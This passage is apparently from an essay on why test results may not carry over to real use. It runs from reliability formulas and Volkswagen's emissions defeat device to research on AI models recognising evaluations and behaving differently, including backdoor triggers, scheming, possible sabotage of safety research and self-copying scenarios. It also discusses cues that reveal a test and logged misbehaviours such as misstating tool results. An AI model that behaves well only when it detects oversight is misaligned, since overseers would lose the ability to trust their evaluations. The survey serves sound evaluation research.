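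This is why a long clean record can be convincing in one case and not in another. If engineers have good reason to put d at 0.001, the same test result gives a total of 0.0013, and most of the remaining risk is the kind that more testing can reduce. The previous section's questions about copies, conditions and mechanisms are ways of judging d. The formula doesn't make d easier to judge, but it shows when the answer depends on it.

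The 3.09% total is the chance of failure in a single use. Over 100 uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 19% if the uses are otherwise independent. That includes a 10% chance that the difference exists, which makes failure practically certain, and about 9% from ordinary failures without it. Treating the uses as 100 independent risks of 3.09% would give about 96%, which is wrong because the difference is present either in every use or in none.

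For the same reason, the first few real uses are very informative. If the difference existed, ten uses in a row would all go well only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). So if all ten go well, the chance that the difference exists falls from 10% to about 0.3%, and the risk on the next use falls from 0.0309 to about 0.0019. Those ten uses reduce the risk far more than three million trials in the test environment. With most products, people can easily get this evidence by starting with a few uses and watching what happens, but they can't do that in a critical try.

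### Confidence from past safe operation

Safety engineers reached a version of the same formula by asking how sure an assessor has to be. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who believes, with a remaining doubt x, that a system's failure rate is below y. In the worst case, the system fails at the rate y if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure is therefore at most

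(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

This is the earlier formula with x as the chance of a relevant difference, y as the failure rate without it, and q set to 1.

Engineers sometimes reason that they can safely claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if they are confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. By this formula, they need to be 99.91% confident of the lower rate. To claim 1 in 100,000, they would need more than 99.999% confidence in a rate lower still, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence or that others would believe them.

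Assuming certain failure is extreme, but even a moderate doubt can account for most of the average failure rate. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety system. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine, as a group, were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their answers implied an average failure rate of about 1 in 100 because they gave a small probability to much higher rates.

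Safe operation can remove much of this doubt quickly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any operation, the expert can conclude only that the probability of failure is below 0.0105. Each occasion when the system has to act is called a demand. After one successful demand, the limit falls to 0.0030, and after 50 it falls to 0.00057.

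The limit falls so fast because high failure rates are the easiest to rule out. A system that always fails can't succeed even once, and one that fails half the time is very unlikely to succeed ten times in a row. Failure rates too low to have shown up yet remain possible.

Further operation then helps less. On these assumptions the limit never falls below the original 0.0005, however long the system runs without failing, because the expert hasn't said how far below that the rate might be. The limit can fall further if the expert also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults. That might be reasonable for a very simple program that someone has checked mathematically, but less so for a complex one.

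The 50 demands also have to be representative of real use, and the testers must recognise every failure. If the test environment may differ from deployment, passing the tests can't remove the doubt about that difference. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe how this problem has become more prominent. Faster computers have made it possible to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so the number of tests is less often the limit. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the method of checking the answers is right. They also correct a common misreading of their earlier work, which people had cited as showing that failure rates such as 1 in 10,000 were the best anyone could demonstrate. They had never set a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about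 it.

The same approach gives a fairer account of driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list describes revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking how much the driving adds to the confidence people had beforehand. The contributor thinks this is more realistic because nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some reason to trust it. The calculation still assumes that nothing relevant changes, which the contributor accepts is normally wrong. But it is a useful check, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

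### Bounds on the difference

Machine learning researchers have looked for guarantees that don't depend on anyone's opinion about d. The best-known one, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, is for models that sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Let h be one model from some family of models, and write e_test(h) and e_use(h) for its error rates in tests and in use. Then

e_use(h) ≤ e_test(h) + D + λ.

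D measures how much the two environments differ for this family of models. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of models in the family, between how often a pair disagrees in tests and how often it disagrees in use. The other term, λ, is the smallest total error, in tests plus use, that any one model in the family could achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most D more often than in tests, and in tests they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So h's error rate in use is at most e_use(h*) + D + e_test(h) + e_test(h*), which is the right-hand side of the bound.

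If a model makes 1% errors in tests, D is 5% and λ is 2%, its error rate in use is at most 8%. Researchers can estimate D from inputs alone, without knowing the right answers. But to know λ, they need right answers from the deployment environment, which they may not have. The bound is of little use for rare disasters. If the acceptable failure rate is one in a million, a D of just 1% makes the bound at least 10,000 times higher than that rate.

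Passing tests doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe in real use unless we assume something about how the tests and real use are related. Kaur argues this by imagining a model that is harmful only on one kind of input, which makes up a tiny share of the tests but nearly all of real use. The model will probably pass the tests, but it will be harmful nearly all the time once deployed.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly such a case can mislead a tester who sees only a model's outputs. Call the dangerous kind of input a trigger. It makes up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of real use, and it raises the average harm by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, any method of estimating the harm in use will, for either the safe model or the unsafe one, be wrong on average by at least

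(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose owner lives where it nearly always snows. Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000 and in 90% of the owner's driving, and the car always fails in it, so L is 1. After 1,000 tests the guaranteed error is about 0.2. The chance that no test included snow is about 90%, and in that case a car that can drive in snow would have the same record as one that can't. By the rule of three in reverse, the testers need about 3/ε, or 30,000, random tests to have a 95% chance of meeting snow at least once.

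A tester who thinks of snow can test in it. Srivastava also derives a limit for testers who choose each test based on earlier results, but it is much weaker. It relies on scattering the triggers at random so that no strategy can find them, which on average makes them just as rare in use as in tests. To keep a trigger hidden from a clever tester but common in use, Srivastava has to assume something like a secret key that is present in the deployment environment and missing from the tests. Snow has no such key, though someone could deliberately build a hidden backdoor this way.

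These worst-case results prove that tests of outputs alone can't rule out every dangerous model, but they don't show how probable such models are. That probability is still part of d, and people have to estimate it from other evidence.

### Evidence that lowers d or q

Repeating the same kind of test mostly lowers p. To lower d, people need evidence about the differences between testing and real use. They can vary the test conditions one at a time, since each change that doesn't affect the results makes one possible difference less worrying. They can also compare test inputs with real ones. Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions.

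The benchmarks are meant to imitate people who attack a model, and such people may not write like ordinary users. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about everyday use. Kaur also knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether the benchmarks represent attackers well. Developers can also forecast a new model's behaviour from recorded conversations with an older one, which brings the test inputs closer to real ones.

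Testers can also look for evidence inside the system. Srivastava analyses a probe that reads a model's internal state to tell whether a trigger is active. The number of samples the probe needs depends on its accuracy, not on how rare the trigger is in tests. However, the analysis gives the probe inputs from the deployment environment, where the trigger is common, and a tester who had those inputs could learn much just by watching the outputs. The analysis also assumes the probe's accuracy is known, and measuring it raises the same question of whether test results carry over to real use.

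Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of errors without a separate test for each error. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. The proof doesn't cover anything the description omits, even if it matters in use.

Engineers can lower q by arranging for something else to prevent the failure even if the difference is there. Bishop and colleagues describe how this helped with Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one. The software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for the hardware's reliability. Regulators accepted the system on that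 basis, and later tests that represented real operation supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

A backup helps less if the same difference can defeat it, as happened with Ariane 5's second guidance unit.

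## Systems that can tell a test from real use

Some systems behave differently because they are being tested, so repeating the test gives the same misleading result every time. The difference between a vacuum chamber and orbit is not of this kind, because equipment has weight in the chamber and is weightless in orbit whether or not anyone is testing it.

The LessWrong commenter who in August 2025 proposed the definition of testing in advance also imagined a satellite with this problem. A switch on the outside selects either a test mode or a launch mode, which run significantly different software. By law, its makers may test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode. Even if they fix every fault they find, they will have little idea what will happen after launch, and can only hope that the two modes share enough code for the repairs to work in both.

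Engineers can often calculate how weightlessness will affect a satellite, but no law of physics connects the imaginary satellite's test mode to its launch mode. More testing in test mode can show that p, the failure rate in tests, is low, but it doesn't measure q, the failure rate in use if the difference between testing and use matters. The satellite's makers could at least read the launch-mode code. AI developers have nothing so readable, and the commenter's real concern was an AI that can tell whether it has a genuine chance to take over.

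### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold cars that worked much like this satellite. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that their software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the Congressional Research Service, Volkswagen admitted installing the software, which was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

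A laboratory emissions test is easy to detect because the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If a regulator had repeated the test 1,000 times, the software would have detected it every time and the cars would have passed. By the rule of three, the regulator could have put the failure rate below 0.3%, even though the cars exceeded the emissions limit in nearly all normal driving.

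In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed the laboratory test on rollers.

American law already banned such software, known as a defeat device, but the standard test could not detect it. On September 25, 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, EPA told carmakers in a letter that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own tests. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reprints the letter. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union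 have had to meet a nitrogen oxide limit on the road as well as in the laboratory.

Road tests work because they take place where cars are used, and regulators can test there safely. A car that fails adds only an afternoon's pollution. Regulators could not test this way if a single failure in real use were a disaster.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

An AI model can learn from its training data what tests look like, so it can end up with something similar to a defeat device without anyone writing one into it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may recognize a test without saying so. It may also say that it is being tested and behave no differently, or behave differently for some reason other than to pass.

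Suppose a waiter recognises a food critic. The waiter may keep quiet, or tell the cooks, who may carry on as usual. If the news makes the cooks nervous and they burn the sauce, they aren't trying to win a good review, but the review will make the restaurant seem worse than it usually is. If they take special care with the critic's plate to get a better review, they are doing what Volkswagen's software did, and the review will make the restaurant seem better than it usually is.

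*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise a test when asked. Its 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, include chats and coding sessions. A model read each transcript and answered up to five closed questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to hurt anyone in the real world. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

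Each model's performance is given as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each commercial family, the newest model tested did best, so later models may do better still.

These numbers depend partly on the method. A set of questions that works well for one model can understate another's ability by up to 0.08. The numbers also depend on which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts. When six models judged one another's real coding sessions, all six found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic.

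Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Models that seem to know they are being tested are sometimes only recognizing a format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models that anyone can download and found that 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real use. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts whose format no longer indicated their purpose, so some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622. Two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 fell to about 0.5, because they had been treating anything that looked like a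 benchmark as a test.

A model can behave differently in tests without understanding that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software recognized tests from a few measurements that were typical of them. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when they look like benchmark questions, and real users rarely write that way, its test results will make it look safer than it is in real use. Testers can fix this fairly easily by changing the format of the questions.

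### Which cues give a test away

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. The task may be suspicious, or the simulation around it may look fake, for example when a tool returns implausible results.

To study the environment alone, the institute took tasks from records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and gave those tasks to models in a simulated version of the same software. The models then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick out the test. Most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

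The institute then used the same simulator for the scenarios it was worried about, in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models could distinguish these scenarios from real sessions, often because the work was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high. A more realistic simulator would not remove that cue. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

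A test can still be valid when its task makes the model suspect that it is being tested. If people also give models that task in real use, the model will suspect a test there too and should behave the same way. The suspicion becomes a problem when people have so far given models the task only in tests, which is true of many of the situations that safety researchers most want to study.

Larger models seem to recognize tests by different cues than smaller ones do. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. Another model sorted the explanations into types. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or obviously invented details. At around 12 billion parameters,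 about 60% did, and about 35% were based on memories of known benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

They also took 200 prompts that the models strongly associated with tests and tried to make them look like real use. Rewriting the prompts changed the model's verdict 48% of the time on average. Adjusting the model's internal state changed it 27% of the time, and doing both changed it about 70% of the time. Among the three Gemma models, rewriting was least effective on the largest. All six models are tiny by current standards. The explanation a model gives may also not be its real reason. But if the trend continues, cleaning up the format of tests will help less as models improve.

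### Recognition that models don't mention

Testers often look for test awareness by reading what a model writes, including any reasoning before its answer. In the UK institute's sabotage scenarios, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute could not read GPT-5's reasoning.

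A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition inside six open models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer they calculated

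v = average of (activations for the real framing − activations for the test framing).

This gives a direction from "test" to "real use", and the researchers could score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. At each model's best layer, the score separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Unlike the original pairs, the chats and benchmarks also differed in topic and style, which may have made them easier to separate.

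The same models rarely mentioned tests in their answers. Each model answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times, and another model rated the answers from 0 (no sign of awareness of a test) to 3 (strategically adapting to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0, and at most 0.2% got a 3. The prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely to produce a mention. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated at least as strongly.

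Even so, the direction has some influence on what models write. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards "test" while a model was answering, the average rating rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in three of the four models. The fourth gave irregular results and often didn't answer.

Another method is to give a model a harmless habit that reveals when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers had trained some models to believe that during evaluations they should use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code. Extra type hints therefore show that the model has recognised a test, even if it doesn't say so. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* reports that these models normally mentioned nearly all the tests they recognised. But when they had to answer without reasoning, they often added the type hints without mentioning a test.

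*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a similar marker to see how a model responds to being told about its situation. Telling the model in one sentence that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. This makes sense because people can also test a deployed model.

Reading a model's reasoning may be a good way to detect test awareness in models that reason openly, but finding no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model, showed test-aware behaviour with no sign of that awareness in its written reasoning.

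### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test and behaves well might have behaved well anyway. To find out if recognising the test affected its behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model identifies the situation as a test while keeping everything else the same.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. However, a feature that responds to suspicious content might also help a model notice real wrongdoing, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour for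 that reason instead.

The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK institute found similar evidence in open models. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, newer open models mention being tested more often, and this makes them look safer than they are.

The effect of test awareness may also depend on the kind of test a model believes it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, and measured how often it then complied with requests. All six thoughts about safety tests shifted compliance in one direction, by 1.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while four of the five about capability tests shifted it in the other, by 2.3 to 10.0 points. Averaging over all kinds of awareness could therefore hide real effects that cancel out.

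Other experiments found little effect, or one that doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave better when they detect a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different wordings added. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2%, while adding instead a statement that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If these models were behaving well only for the test, they should have complied more when told the situation was real. Perhaps both statements made the requests seem more serious.

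Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and added wording in that experiment showed a statistically significant change. The researchers had also tried a cruder method, searching the answers for keywords, which found only one significant change. Some null results may therefore come from measurements too crude to detect a change.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes two further studies. In one, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied by more than 1% when they thought they were being observed. In the other, mentioning a test had limited effect on what models did. The evidence so far shows that recognising a test changes some models' behaviour in some situations, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in general. Researchers also can't easily predict the effect from how well a model recognises tests. When Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of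 recognition, behaviour and internal control in pairs, only one of 15 correlations was significant.

Even when recognising a test clearly changes a model's behaviour, the reason may be unclear. The model might behave better because it is scheming, meaning that it hides aims its developers would reject, or because it is sycophantic and does whatever it thinks the researchers want to see. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more sycophantic made them better at detecting signs of a test. In one open model, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy increased its awareness of being tested about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming.

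These experiments measured awareness rather than motives, so they don't rule out scheming, but they do show that heightened awareness of tests is not specific to scheming. In real use, a sycophantic model would probably keep trying to please its users, whereas a scheming one might wait for a chance to act on its own aims.

### Regime leakage

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) works out how much test results can prove when a system may be able to recognise a test. The regime, R, is either evaluation or deployment. The system can't observe R directly, but chooses an action A based on the interaction Z, such as the prompts and the conversation so far. *Regime leakage* means that Z contains cues about R, which the system can use to follow one rule in tests and another in real use.

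The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the interaction reveals about the regime. It is zero if tests look exactly like real use. If the harm from an action ranges from 0 to B, the average harm in tests and the average harm in use differ by at most

B √(2 I(Z; R)).

The system's actions can't contain more information about whether it is being tested than the interaction did. If they contain very little, the system must choose nearly the same mix of actions in testing and in real use. It then does nearly the same amount of harm in both, provided the same action counts as equally harmful in each. Deleting files in a simulator hurts nobody, for example, so testers have to score the action as if the files were real.

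The bound is useful only when tests are extremely realistic. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1% of B, the mutual information must be at most 0.00005. With equal numbers of tests and real uses, the best possible detector would then be right only about 50.5% of the time. If it were right 62% of the time, as the best model was on the UK institute's ordinary tasks, the bound would be about 24% of B. But the bound describes only what a system could do with the cues, and a system that ignores them may behave identically in tests and in real use.

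The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clean test record favours a good model over a bad one. The good model never misbehaves, while the bad one misbehaves 10% of the time unless it recognises a test. The table assumes that both pass 520 tests and that the bad model recognises each test independently of the others.

| Share of tests the bad model recognises | How often it misbehaves in tests | Factor in favour of the good model |
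|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | about 6 × 10²³ |
| 90% | 1% | 186 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

If a model recognises every test, passing them is no evidence that it will behave well in real use, however many tests there are. The tests may share a cue, such as an odd simulator, in which case a bad model might recognise either all of them or none.

A model that rarely recognizes real use on average can still be unsafe, because a cue can be rare in tests but common in real use, like snow in the earlier example of a self-driving car. If a cue appears in 5% of real situations and one test in 10,000, a detector based on it would be right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet a model that misbehaves whenever it sees the cue would do so in 5% of real use. Safety depends on whether the model can clearly identify any real situations as real, which average scores like AUROC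 don't measure well.

Misbehaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, because a model trying to pass would avoid misbehaving. But misbehaviour can also mislead. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has recognised that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

Santos-Grueiro also tried to train models not to use the cues. During training, a small classifier predicted from the model's last-layer activations whether the model was in a test or in real use, and the model was adjusted to make this prediction harder. The experiments used two open models with three deliberately created faults: agreeing with a flat-earther, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and revealing a memorised secret in a debugging mode.

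In five of the six combinations of model and fault, the fault disappeared at some strength of training. The exception was insecure code in Qwen, which persisted at every strength. In Llama, all three faults disappeared at moderate strengths but returned when the training was stronger. For the flat-earth fault in Qwen, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance well before the model stopped agreeing with flat-earth claims. A model may therefore still be using a cue that a classifier can't find.

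### If a model behaves well either way

A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't make the results misleading if the model behaves equally well whether or not it recognises the test. The small effects of test awareness in many open models are consistent with this. The UK institute also found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often mentioned that it might be in a test.

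This is a reasonable objection to treating every sign of awareness as a sign of danger. But tests that a model recognises can't establish that it is like the honest shopkeeper, because a dishonest shopkeeper would also pass. This problem has already affected real assessments. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results were unreliable.

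Testers can check whether a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test by weakening that recognition and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved worse. Unchanged behaviour would have been reassuring only if the researchers had removed the recognition itself and not just the model's mentions of it. Testers can also compare how a model behaves in tests that it finds easy to recognise and in tests that it finds hard. If it behaves the same in both, a large change in real use is less likely, though a cue that never appears in tests could still trigger one.

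People can also look at real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did. This works well for common, survivable failures such as bad advice or careless code, and the records can help testers build tests that are harder to recognise. It works badly for failures that a model would attempt only when sure of success. The UK institute acknowledges that a model might sabotage safety research only when highly confident of not being caught, and the institute's tests could have missed such a model.

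## Building tests from records of real use

Most tests that developers run before releasing an AI model use questions and scenarios written for testing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models do on such tests and how they behave in real use. Part of the gap arises because a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can measure something other than what its makers intended. For example, a model may use a shortcut to get a multiple-choice question right.

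Other harms appear only once people use the model. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also can't think of every way someone will phrase a request. Researchers have got around models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

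### Answer formats and questionnaires

Even the answer format can change a safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. Without the list, scores were 4.8 percentage points higher on a benchmark for social bias and 19.6 points higher on one for sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test included for comparison.

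Gringras attributes the gap to the whole method of measurement, because a program picked out the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. The gap therefore doesn't show that removing the list made the models safer. But people rarely give a deployed model a list of answers, so a developer with only the multiple-choice score doesn't know how far it applies to real use.

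A product can also change the format without its developers noticing. Gringras ran six models inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. Two of them hardly affected the average safety score. The third splits a question into parts and has the model answer them separately. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, apparently because it usually dropped the list of answers. The effect differed between models. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower in this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

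In many safety tests, testers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for instance by running code or sending emails. In one of their examples, the tester tells a model that its developers will replace it tomorrow and that it has access to the company's files, then asks whether it would secretly copy itself.

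An agent actually in that position would receive a jumble of office messages: colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, an email about upgrading to a new model. Nobody would point out that the upgrade would replace the agent, or suggest that it could copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that we don't yet know whether such answers predict what agents do. Psychologists face the same question with extraversion questionnaires, which are useful only if people who score high on them also act like extraverts elsewhere.

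### How deployment simulation works

Developers already have a large supply of realistic test inputs in the conversations people had with their previous model. *Deployment simulation* uses these conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT:

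1. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another AI model, following fixed instructions, checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show a given kind is the forecast of its rate after release.
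5. After release, the researchers use the same instructions to check a sample of the new model's real replies, and compare the results with the forecast.

This is a good test, judged by the earlier questions about copies and conditions. The model tested is the one people will use, and the inputs are a fair sample of what people recently asked. The researchers also don't have to guess which requests will cause trouble.

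Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search.

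The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the method and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its published safety assessments, but they cover only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds, the simulation's predictions were correct for 84% of such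 changes.

There were only thirteen cases, and three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on the extremist-content prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. The perfect scores are still a weakness of the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show which model will do worse.

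The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a doubling counts the same whether the misbehaviour is rare or common. The correlation was partly easy to achieve because some misbehaviours are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented false information as fact about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and the previous model's record would already have shown a large difference between the two.

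The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
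| Presenting false information as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the simulation correctly predicted large changes. In the last three, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than using the simulation.

Over all 20 kinds, the simulation did not beat that simple assumption. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that it would, with each forecast scored by how improbable it made the actual counts. The simulation did better on 11 kinds but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were really better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

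The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation would have come out ahead without its bad forecast for false information, but it would have been much further behind without its excellent forecast for tool results.

The simulation was better than the simple assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. We would expect this pattern from a method that detects real changes but adds some error of its own. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so this result and the 92% figure are of limited practical use.

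The simulation also gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts for six of the nine kinds they cover (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

### The forecast that was 21 times too low

The simulation's worst error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled.

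To find the cause, Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on its own users' real conversations. Because the requests were now the right ones, any remaining error had to come mostly from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors remained, including this one. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on requests from its own users and on those from GPT-5.2's users. If the environment had been perfect, the largest error from using the older requests would have been a factor of about 2.5.

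The users' requests had therefore changed less than one might fear, and the relevant difference was in the system that answered them. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a different software pipeline for generating replies, which they have since replaced. As with Ariane 5's guidance software, the testers had carefully reproduced one part of the conditions of real use and overlooked another.

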